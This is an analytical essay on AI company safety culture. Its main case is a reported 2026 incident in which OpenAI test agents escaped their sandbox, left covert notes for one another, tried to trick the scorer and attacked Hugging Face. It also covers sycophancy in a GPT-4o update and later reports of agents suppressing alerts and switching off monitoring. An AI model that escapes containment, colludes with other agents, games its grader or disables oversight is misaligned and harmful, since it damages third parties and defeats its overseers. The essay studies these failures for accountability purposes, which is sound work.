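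Those checks would not have prevented the July failure, because xAI never described the July update as unauthorised. Somebody would have had to test the updated bot on hostile posts before release to catch the problem. xAI attributed the failure to a piece of code and named no person, but people wrote, approved and deployed that code. July is therefore the clearest systemic failure of the three.

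Three failures in five months, each following a change to Grok's instructions, suggest that xAI had a lasting weakness in how it controlled such changes. There are two reasons for caution. xAI has not named the employees involved, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same person made both unauthorised edits. Grok also answers in public, so its failures are easier to notice than those of a chatbot used in private.

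The first unauthorised edit shielded Musk from criticism, and the second promoted a claim about South Africa that he had made himself. There is no public evidence that he ordered either. But under Australia's criminal code, one factor in judging a company's culture is whether the employee reasonably expected a senior manager to approve. If the employees who made these edits reasonably expected approval, the edits came partly from xAI's culture even though they broke its rules. xAI could help to settle this by publishing the record of edits, the employees' reasons and any tests it ran before the July update.

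### The update that flattered everyone

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they typed. In one widely shared exchange it congratulated a person who had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and published a review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. Sycophancy is the researchers' word for a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

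According to the review, OpenAI had added a new reward to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened another part of the training that had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test that measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose the good results over the testers' doubts and released the update, which the review called the wrong decision.

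The two favourable signals were less independent than they looked, because OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both to train the model and, along with other measures, to judge the trial. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. The expert testers were the main check that did not depend on pleasing users, but OpenAI overruled them.

Nobody seems to have broken a rule, and another manager with the same evidence would probably have made the same choice, so the failure was systemic by the substitution test. The response test gives a mixed result. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time without building a test for it, but the company withdrew the update quickly. It also announced that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when the metrics looked good.

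Testers' doubts can justify delaying an update although, in OpenAI's defence, testers are often uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. Suppose 10 out of 100 updates are bad, and testers have doubts about 8 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 good ones. Of the 26 updates they doubt, 8, or 31%, are bad. Good results on tests that cannot detect flattery do not lower that chance. A manager who always overruled the testers would be right more than two-thirds of the time, but a 31% chance of a bad update is high when about 500 million people use the product every week and a delay would last only a few days.

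OpenAI has not published how often its testers had raised such doubts before, or how often they were right. Nearly everything known about the decision comes from the company, though its account is more believable because it admits something embarrassing.

It is also unclear whether the problem has recurred. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT. The states allege that the chatbot encourages paranoia and only pretends to be agreeable and compassionate. OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the model. If the states are right, the April update was an extreme case of a lasting tendency. But their suits cover much more than flattery and do not show that the fault in the April update came back.

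### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how good its newest models were at hacking. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps with little human direction. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed-off computing environment without internet access. Hundreds of them got out and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and data.

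OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it describe a series of warnings that began two months earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note for other agents on an internal service | No response recorded |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet without permission | Around this time, a team noticed the notes and the internet access |
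| 27 June | Their activity set off a security alert | Responders traced it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
| 4–6 July | They overloaded the internal service | The security team took it offline and closed the gaps it had found |
| 7–8 July | They got out again and set up a new message board | OpenAI had restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
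| 19–20 July | They gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and contact Hugging Face |

The intrusion gave the agents access to some of Hugging Face's private data. Hugging Face said the agents reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected.

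*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of two outside organisations, the evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. Most agents already had the answer they needed but feared that the scorer would reject it because they had cheated. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were worried about, so the attack gained them nothing.

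OpenAI did not help write these findings or pay for them, but it did agree the scope of the investigation. The investigators studied events from 7 to 13 July, using about 1,300 records that OpenAI supplied, and the agreement excluded the company's safeguards and its own inquiry. According to beSpacific's 2026 reprint of the report, three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. A commenter on the LessWrong copy criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week, but OpenAI is still the main public source on what its staff knew in May and June.

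California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and speed before safety. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its own policies. It also states that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

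California has yet to prove any of this in court, and a judgment may not settle the question about culture. The suit relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so a judge could rule for the state without deciding why OpenAI's staff acted as they did. Some official statements are also loosely worded. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, says the company "released" an experimental model in July, whereas OpenAI says the main model was internal and never meant for release.

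California's complaint and OpenAI's account also differ on how the company found out. California says OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI says its own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and that the two companies worked out the connection the next day by comparing stolen login details. In both versions, OpenAI did not detect the attack itself for about a week. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also lists OpenAI's ignorance of the attack among its main points.

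### Rogue agents, careless staff or a badly run test?

No human told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some of them wrote in their reasoning that it was probably unauthorised before they went ahead. This gives some support to the account of "rogue" AI that California rejects in its complaint. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the event an "outlier scenario", which in statistical terms would be a special cause. It describes a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, agents that would not give up, and messages that misled other agents.

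OpenAI's own timeline makes it hard to accept that the combination was still unexpected by July, though it may have been in early May. On 8 May an agent with an impossible task kept trying for a long time and attacked the internal service to get what it needed. Four days later another agent in a similar position wrote the first note to its peers. All three ingredients had therefore appeared together two months before the attack, and a team at OpenAI had seen some of the results by the end of May.

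The 80 incidents, if California's figure is right, also suggest a systemic failure, even though any single run may be very unlikely to go wrong. Suppose the 80 came from 2 million runs, a rate of one in 25,000. A company doing 100,000 runs a week should then expect about four losses of control every week. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real number of runs, or how serious most of the incidents were.

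Staff error looks like a more promising explanation, because on 27 June somebody who could have stopped the run advised against stopping it. Whether this was an individual lapse depends on what the rules required. If OpenAI's written policy told staff to stop a run after such an alert, the advice broke that policy, and an investigator would want to know whether staff usually ignored it. If there was no clear rule, another responder might well have given the same advice. OpenAI says it has since clarified its rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run, which suggests that the old ones were unclear.

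A mistake by the on-call staff cannot explain the other missed chances either. The team that noticed the notes in May did not get the leaders of the July response to understand what the notes meant. Those leaders repaired the internal service and let the tests resume without knowing that agents had been using the service to communicate, although responders had worked this out on 27 June. Diane Vaughan called this kind of failure at NASA "structural secrecy".

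The way OpenAI ran the test explains the most. Before July, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI kept giving agents tasks that might be impossible, let the most persistent ones use a huge amount of computing power, and gave them no acceptable way to stop.

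OpenAI also left out protections that it used elsewhere. It later found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product made a model more than 100 times less likely to break into computer systems during this kind of test. There was a good reason to leave some protections off, since testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But that reason does not apply to monitoring. OpenAI already had programs that read models' reasoning and raise an alarm, and it used them on many training runs but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. However, it tuned them after it knew what to look for, so they might have done worse at the time.

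By the removal test, the attack would probably have happened without any particular agent or employee, but probably not if somebody had been watching the tests closely. California's complaint calls the attack foreseeable, which fits OpenAI's own account well. The complaint also blames a culture that values speed over safety, but that claim needs evidence that is not yet public, such as why OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July and whether anyone argued for waiting. A company that cared deeply about safety could have made the same mistakes if its teams did not talk to each other.

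*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason to look beyond the agents. It draws on safety science, the study of accidents in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, to argue that accidents come from the way people, machines and incentives interact, and can happen even when no single part fails. It therefore rejects talk of risk "from AI", as if AI were a disaster in itself. That goes too far in this case, because parts did fail, including software with previously unknown flaws, and ordinary programs in the same environment would not have looked for those flaws. The agents' tendencies were part of the cause, but OpenAI's testing system turned them into an attack on another company.

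### Who is the individual when the agents share a model?

Tests for individual lapses depend on telling individuals apart. An agent is one run of a model on one task, and hundreds of agents can run on the same model at once, so "the individual" could be a single agent or the model that all the agents share.

The substitution test gives an unusually clear result when applied to a single agent. Roughly 58% of the agents that used the message board (700 of 1,200) joined the attack, so a replacement would more likely than not have done the same. Removing one agent would also have changed little. Greenblatt describes how one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face and hundreds of others were using it within hours.

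Some agents refused. One wrote that what the others were doing was "clearly unethical", and another tried to stop the transfer of private data. A LessWrong reader wanted to know these agents' names so that people could honour them. But an agent that refused may have run on the same model as one that attacked, and behaved differently only because of its task, what it had read and chance. Its refusal is better understood as one piece of evidence about the model, much as one honest act is evidence about a person who sometimes lies.

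The agents also influenced each other, as colleagues do. One hesitated because it recognised that it should not harm real systems, but it went ahead after another wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The 700 agents' decisions were not independent, because the agents shared their training and read the same messages. Treating them as 700 separate employees would greatly overestimate how much evidence they provide.

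An investigator who treats the model as the individual has to ask whether a different model would have done the same in that environment. Greenblatt attributes roughly 5% of the activity to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that doesn't show whether the two models behaved differently unless we also know how many of the agents ran on Sol. If 5% of them did, Sol was as likely to attack as the main model. If half did, agents on the main model were on average 19 times as active as those on Sol. OpenAI could find the number in its records.

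A brokerage that hires a dishonest adviser can say that he became dishonest elsewhere, but OpenAI trained this model itself. In its review, OpenAI found that attempts to probe off-limits systems and to message other agents without permission became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Training had rewarded some of the probing, and OpenAI accepts that this may have made the model more inclined to do it. So an investigator who concludes that the fault lay with the model still has to examine the company that trained it.

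### Would another company have done the same?

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* offers some support for this. It reports that, according to METR, Anthropic has described similar incidents in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR has also documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

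If every company has such incidents, part of the cause is how the industry trains and tests its models. That makes the failure more systemic but does not excuse OpenAI, just as a customs officer is not excused because everyone at the post takes bribes. The companies' incidents are hard to compare, however, because cheating on a test inside a company's own systems is less serious than a multi-day attack on another company, and because the number of incidents found depends on how hard each company looks. Companies would need to define incidents the same way and report how many runs they had checked before anyone could tell which of them controls its agents best.

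Google and Anthropic have had failures similar to the other two cases. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini model from generating pictures of people after it produced images of Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War. Google explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people but not allowed for requests for which a range was plainly wrong. No employee had acted without the company's knowledge, so the case resembles Grok's July failure more than its earlier ones. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised structural changes and a better launch process, which amounted to accepting that the fault was systemic.

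In August and September 2025, three software faults made some answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse for several weeks. Anthropic admitted in its review that its tests had not picked up the decline users were complaining about, and that it had no clear way to connect those complaints to its recent changes. The faults did much less harm than the flattering update, but in both cases people had noticed a problem that the company's measurements missed.

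Two of the three main cases come from OpenAI partly because it published long reviews of them. A company that had the same failures and kept quiet would look better, so these cases cannot show that OpenAI is worse than its competitors.

### Drift or learning?

Barkett and colleagues argue in their September 2026 paper that AI companies are drifting in the way other organisations did before well-known disasters. Besides the Challenger launch, they study the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators had become used to handling faults informally, and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, for which Boeing's own employees had done much of the regulator's safety work. They find four mechanisms in these cases. Under pressure to produce, people who urge caution have to prove their case, people mistake past success for safety, information fails to reach those who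 need it, and independent oversight weakens.

The three AI cases fit parts of this pattern. OpenAI's testers had only a feeling to set against good numbers, so the burden of proof was on those urging caution. The warnings of May and June 2026 did not reach the right people. Outside oversight was weak because OpenAI helped decide what METR and Redwood could examine.

The paper's central idea, the normalisation of deviance, fits less well. The decision on 27 June to let the run continue looks like an example, but on 5 July OpenAI treated the damage as a security incident and took the internal service offline. Its mistake was to repair the software without removing the impossible tasks or adding the missing monitors. The sequence also took two months, whereas NASA flew with damaged seals for years.

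A defender of the companies can reply that a young field learns from small failures, and that these three were fairly small. Nobody at OpenAI knew how much flattery would upset users or how far agents would go to cheat, and the company now knows both. Barkett and colleagues concede that much of their evidence, such as revised safety policies, would look the same if the companies were learning, and that people in AI are far more aware of such dangers than NASA or Boeing were. They suggest checking whether companies change their rules when new safety information arrives, which would point to learning, or when competitors make a move, which would point to drift.

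By that standard, OpenAI's responses mostly look like learning. After the flattering update, it changed its release process. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused some of its training, kept its largest planned run on hold and required monitoring for tests of its most capable models. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now pause the activity within 30 minutes unless they can show that the alert is false. OpenAI spent time and money on these measures, and it adopted them after a failure rather than a competitor's launch. Less encouragingly, Boone reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Much of OpenAI's response depends on that monitoring.

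An organisation that learns from small failures should also use warnings that do little harm, such as the notes in May and the alert in June. OpenAI made its major changes only after the agents had attacked another company. Both of its reforms, like xAI's in May 2025, came after failures that the public already knew about. If California's figures are correct, OpenAI had more than 50 other incidents that it had not made public. What it changed after each of those, without questions from customers or journalists, would be much better evidence of whether it learns.

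## What do safety jobs at AI companies show about the company?

An AI company may create a safety department because customers and regulators expect one, as Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling predicts. The number and seniority of its safety staff may therefore not show how seriously it takes safety, although outsiders often use them to judge this.

Few people seem to work on AI safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimates that they might fit on a single transatlantic flight. But headcounts depend on who counts as safety staff. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests could count as either a safety researcher or a product developer. If a company moves its safety staff into ordinary research teams, its official safety headcount could fall to zero while the same people do the same work. Asking what safety staff are able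 to do is more useful than counting them.

### What a safety post needs

Suppose the company that skipped its weapons test now appoints a head of safety. She needs information, because she can't act on a skipped test unless somebody tells her about it. She needs resources, such as a second trained tester and enough computing time to run the test. If the test takes a week and the launch is tomorrow, she also needs the power to delay the launch. She needs protection when she objects, because a chief executive who can dismiss her for one delay can prevent any more.

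If a safety job has no protection, whether the person in it objects depends on her courage. Kirby would expect an official with integrity to protest anyway when her institution breaks its promises. But if one head of safety risks her job to stop a launch and her successor would not dare to, the company had a brave employee but has no lasting disposition to listen.

A head of safety who has never delayed a launch is hard to assess. Every model may have been safe, or she may have learned not to ask for delays. An outsider could find out more by asking which launches she had doubts about and what happened when she raised those doubts.

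### Who can stop a release?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each describe posts or committees of this kind in their safety frameworks. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its framework. Google DeepMind has several review bodies, including an AGI Safety Council, named for artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. The table compares these roles and bodies as described in the 2025 versions of the frameworks and related company policies.

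| | OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Google DeepMind: AGI Safety Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Reviews test results and safeguards | Reviews test results and safeguards, and receives anonymous reports from staff | Can review plans for models that reach a warning level |
| Resources | Company leaders decide | Has a duty to see that the work gets enough | Not specified |
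| Power to delay | Advises; the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can overrule them | Decides together with the chief executive | Is one of several bodies whose approval a release may need |
| Protection | Company leaders appoint the members; staff have a policy for raising concerns | The company promises not to retaliate against staff who report breaches | Google's general ban on retaliation applies |

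On paper, Anthropic's officer has the strongest position, because one named person shares the decision with the chief executive. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Shane Legg, who leads Google DeepMind's council, is also a co-founder and senior scientist at his company. Such founders understand the models and are hard to dismiss, so they may need less formal protection than an ordinary employee. But they also have a lot of money and reputation at stake in the company, and they are judging research they help direct.

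OpenAI's group can only advise, so the company's main formal check is the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that this committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a university professor who does not work for the chief executive. But directors who are not at the company every day depend on its managers for information. If the warnings of May and June 2026 did not reach the people leading OpenAI's response in July, a board committee could easily have missed them too.

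OpenAI also has an anonymous "integrity hotline" for staff who do not want to object openly, and it pointed critics to it, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline can pass on information without revealing the caller's identity. It is less useful to someone whose job is to argue against a launch in a meeting, because everyone there knows who objected.

### How OpenAI has reorganised its safety work

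In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within days of each other, and OpenAI merged the team into its wider research. Leike complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time.

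Leike also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune later reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI never provided the share it had promised. The superalignment team had famous leaders and a clear mission, but if these accounts are right, it lacked the computing power it needed.

OpenAI has since closed or moved several other teams. It disbanded its AGI readiness team later in 2024, when the team's senior adviser, Miles Brundage, resigned. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that Brundage did not think OpenAI was ready for AGI. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, six or seven people whose job was to explain the company's mission to staff and the public. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". OpenAI described the change as a routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company.

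The largest change came in July 2026. OpenAI merged safety with research under a new vice-president as Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety team would report to a vice-president of research.

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks from new models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists. Both accounts could be partly right if OpenAI kept the team's name and some of its staff but moved other people or duties elsewhere. Organisation charts from before and after the reported change would probably settle the dispute.

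News of the merger came out on 11 July, while OpenAI's agents were breaking into Hugging Face and more than a week before OpenAI noticed. So the merger was not a response to the attack. It also cannot explain the missed warnings of May and June, when the old structure was still in place. Critics get the order of events wrong when they cite the attack as proof that OpenAI should have kept safety separate.

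### Integration, or the loss of a counterweight?

There is a reasonable case for moving safety staff into research. Safety staff who work beside engineers learn of a strange result the day it appears, and can suggest a change before the company has spent months training a model. Engineers may also stop thinking of safety as another department's job. Closer contact between teams might have helped OpenAI act on the notes that its agents left for each other in May 2026.

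The case against having safety and research report to the same vice-president is that this person can settle a dispute about a launch without anyone above hearing about it. If safety has its own head and she disagrees with the head of research, the dispute goes to the chief executive and perhaps the board. A vice-president in charge of both teams, whose success depends on new models, has a reason to favour the launch. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia had a similar worry about NASA. It recommended that an independent technical authority, with its own funding and no responsibility for schedules or costs, should decide whether the shuttle programme could depart from its technical requirements.

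Moving safety staff into research teams probably gives them better information but may weaken their power to delay a release. Whether this is better than keeping a separate safety team depends on how often the company is under pressure. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that safety staff inside the research teams get 80% of serious problems fixed in ordinary months, but only 40% before a major launch, when their managers overrule them more often. A separate team knows less about the work and gets 60% fixed, whether or not a launch is near.

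| Arrangement | Ordinary month | Before a major launch |
|---|---|---|
| Staff inside research teams | 80% | 40% |
| Separate team | 60% | 60% |
| Both, if they miss problems independently | 92% | 76% |

The figures in the last row come from multiplying the chances that each group misses a problem. In an ordinary month, for example, both miss it 8% of the time (0.2 × 0.4). A company with enough staff can therefore put most of its safety specialists inside research teams and keep a smaller group that reports to someone else.

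OpenAI may have something like this, since its Safety Advisory Group and board committee still existed after the merger and it could still stop a launch. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra around the end of September 2026 because the model had failed its safety tests. This counts against the view that the merger removed every counterweight. But OpenAI was under intense scrutiny over its agents at the time, which would have made any company more careful. A cancelled launch in a quiet year would be better evidence, especially if the company explained who had objected and who had made the decision.

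Frequent reorganisation does some harm whichever arrangement is better, because staff have to relearn whom to warn about a problem each time a team closes. The superalignment team lasted about ten months and the mission alignment team about seventeen.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years. He helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). On 3 October he explained his decision in an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

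Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but wrote that OpenAI was not taking enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next". He mainly criticised what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", releasing a system, watching for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his objection that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable.

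He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and airlines, with several layers of safeguards, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* adds that he thought the mistakes of that summer were typical of how quickly and flexibly people at OpenAI work.

OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It also said it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. These measures are some of the layers Robinson asked for.

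The two sides disagree mainly about how large the failures will be. Trial and error is a sensible way to improve a product if each error is small and reversible. OpenAI took only days to withdraw the update that flattered ChatGPT's users, but it could not undo the theft of another company's data. OpenAI could fairly answer that nobody can list all the ways a new technology will fail before anyone uses it, and that the aviation industry also learned much of what it knows from crashes. But the attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal test of a model that OpenAI did not mean to release, so even a company that released nothing would need the kind of safeguards Robinson described.

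Robinson is a well-placed witness because he worked on the safety reports for a dozen launches. But his diagnosis of the culture is harder to check than a claim that managers refused his team a particular test would be. The essay would be stronger evidence if OpenAI or Robinson showed how often staff asked for more time before those launches and how often they got it.

### Three dismissals

Around the time Robinson resigned, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the incident, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. Kanchwala (2026) names all three in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's original report.

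OpenAI says it fired three safety researchers because an investigation found they had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

The three gave their own account in an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, published on 8 October. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they leaked a story about the company's models to the press. Beyond that, each describes a different situation:

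- Korbak says that he tried to follow OpenAI's policies on outside investigators, which the company was still writing at the time.
- Balesni was working with other companies on a joint commitment to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can check what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. He says he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

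In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak also says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI has not published what information the three mishandled, who received it, which rules they broke or what its investigators found. It is also not public whether other employees did similar things and kept their jobs. The substitution test depends on these facts. If other staff who dealt with METR asked for permission before sharing the same kind of material and Korbak did not, this looks like an individual lapse. If most of them shared it freely and nobody objected until October, OpenAI either changed its rules without telling people or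 enforced them selectively. Wang's account should be the easiest to check, because the company's records would show when she asked IT to remove her access and when she reported the message.

The dismissals could discourage objections even if they were fair. A safety researcher who does not know what the three did wrong cannot tell whether her own emails to METR put her at risk, so her safest response is to write fewer of them. The three researchers say this is already happening. Before the dismissals, 394 OpenAI employees had, by the researchers' count, signed a public petition calling for ways to pace AI development, which is some evidence that staff felt free to speak. If far fewer sign the next petition with similar demands, that would support the researchers' fear.

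They also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. That has not happened so far, and in mid-November OpenAI named METR as one of four outside organisations that would assess its work from within.

Safety researchers can break confidentiality rules like anyone else, so protecting them cannot mean never dismissing them. A company could instead have a body outside management, such as its board's safety committee, review every dismissal of a safety employee before it takes effect. The committee could see the confidential evidence and tell staff whether it agreed with the dismissal, without revealing the details. Staff would then have some reason to believe the company when it said that a colleague's objections had nothing to do with the dismissal.

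### What departures can show

Anthropic has also lost safety staff who criticised the industry or the company. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards, published a resignation letter warning that "the world is in peril" and saying that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not describe a specific decision that Anthropic got wrong, so the letter is much stronger evidence about how he felt there than about the company. Kanchwala reports that another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September because he did not want to take part in a race to build AI that improves itself.

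Such departures don't by themselves show that a company has a bad character, because the people who leave are not a random sample of the staff. Unhappy employees are more likely to go, and angry ones are more likely to publish their reasons. The people who stay are not neutral either, since many own shares that could make them rich and that might lose value if they criticised the company publicly. Until 2024 OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Silence from former staff in those years therefore shows very little about the company.

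Staff turnover is also high throughout the technology industry. Suppose a company has 200 safety employees and 30 of them (15%) leave each year, the same rate as in its other departments. Perhaps 5% of those who leave will publish a critical letter if the company has a healthy culture, compared with 20% if its culture is poor. That would mean one or two letters a year at the healthy company and six at the unhealthy one. If each person decides independently, exactly three letters in a year are somewhat more likely at the healthy company (13%) than at the unhealthy one (8%), though most readers would assume the opposite.

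The letters' content matters more than their number. Leike's complaint about computing power was specific enough for journalists to investigate. Robinson and Leike also made similar complaints more than two years apart, from different jobs, which is the kind of repetition the recurrence test is meant to detect. They are not fully independent witnesses, since Robinson already worked at OpenAI when Leike resigned and could have read his criticism. Still, if a company's safety staff keep describing the same pressure after its teams and managers have changed, one person's grievance is a less likely explanation.

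People who resign also give up pay and influence, which is a reason to believe they are sincere. They can still be mistaken, and some have new employers to please. Leike joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, within two weeks of leaving OpenAI. He may have gone there because he thought it took safety more seriously, so the move does not discredit him, but it gave him a stake in how the two companies compare.

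### What staff surveys and exit data would show

A company could replace much of this guesswork by publishing an anonymous survey of its safety staff. Questions about specific events would be more useful than questions about general satisfaction. Staff could report whether they saw the test results before the last launch, whether they had to drop a test because they lacked computing time, whether anyone changed anything the last time they raised a serious concern, and whether they would raise one again. If 90% had seen the results but only 30% would raise a concern again, the company would know that it needed to improve its protection of staff who speak up more than their access to information. An outside organisation should run the survey, because people who fear for their jobs may not trust their employer to keep it anonymous.

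Such a survey would still miss everyone who had already left. Exit data could fill part of the gap by showing whether safety staff leave more often than other researchers of similar age, pay and seniority. Suppose 15% of the other researchers leave each year. If safety staff had the same underlying rate, a team of 100 would usually lose between about 8 and 22 people a year, varying by chance. If 30 left, the company would have good reason to look for a cause. A team of 20 would usually lose between 0 and 6, so a company would need several years of data to learn much about a small team.

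The most informative record a company could keep would note, for each serious concern, who raised it, whether it delayed anything and whether that person was still there a year later. If 10% of safety staff normally leave within a year but 40% of those who object do, the company probably handles objections badly. Managers might reply that difficult employees both object more and leave more. They could test this by comparing people whose objections succeeded with people whose objections failed. If only the second group tends to leave, the company's response is a more likely cause than the employees' temperament.

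## Do AI companies keep their written safety policies when it costs them?

A safety framework is easy to follow when it requires only what the company would have done anyway. At the invented company, running the weapons test before a release takes a few days' work in a quiet month. The company has to give up far more to run it when the tester is ill, a competitor has just launched and the sales team has promised customers a date. If the company has decoupled its practice from its policy, the gap is most likely to show then.

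### Why the cost matters

Suppose a hospital thinks the company is equally likely to be committed to its safety rules or to have written them for show. A committed company would keep a rule that costs nothing 99% of the time, and a company that wrote the rule for show would keep it 95% of the time. If the hospital sees the company keep the rule, the chance that the company is committed becomes

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 0.51

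or 51%, which is hardly any change. Now suppose that keeping a different rule means losing a month's sales, and that a committed company would do this 80% of the time and the other kind 20% of the time. If the company keeps this rule, the hospital can be 80% confident that it is committed. A second, independent sacrifice of the same kind would raise the figure to 94%.

Keeping a promise that costs little earns a company little credit, but breaking one should worry people. Only 1% of committed companies would break the free rule, compared with 5% of the others, so a company that breaks it is probably not committed. The hospital's confidence should fall to 17%, slightly lower than if the company had broken the expensive rule (20%).

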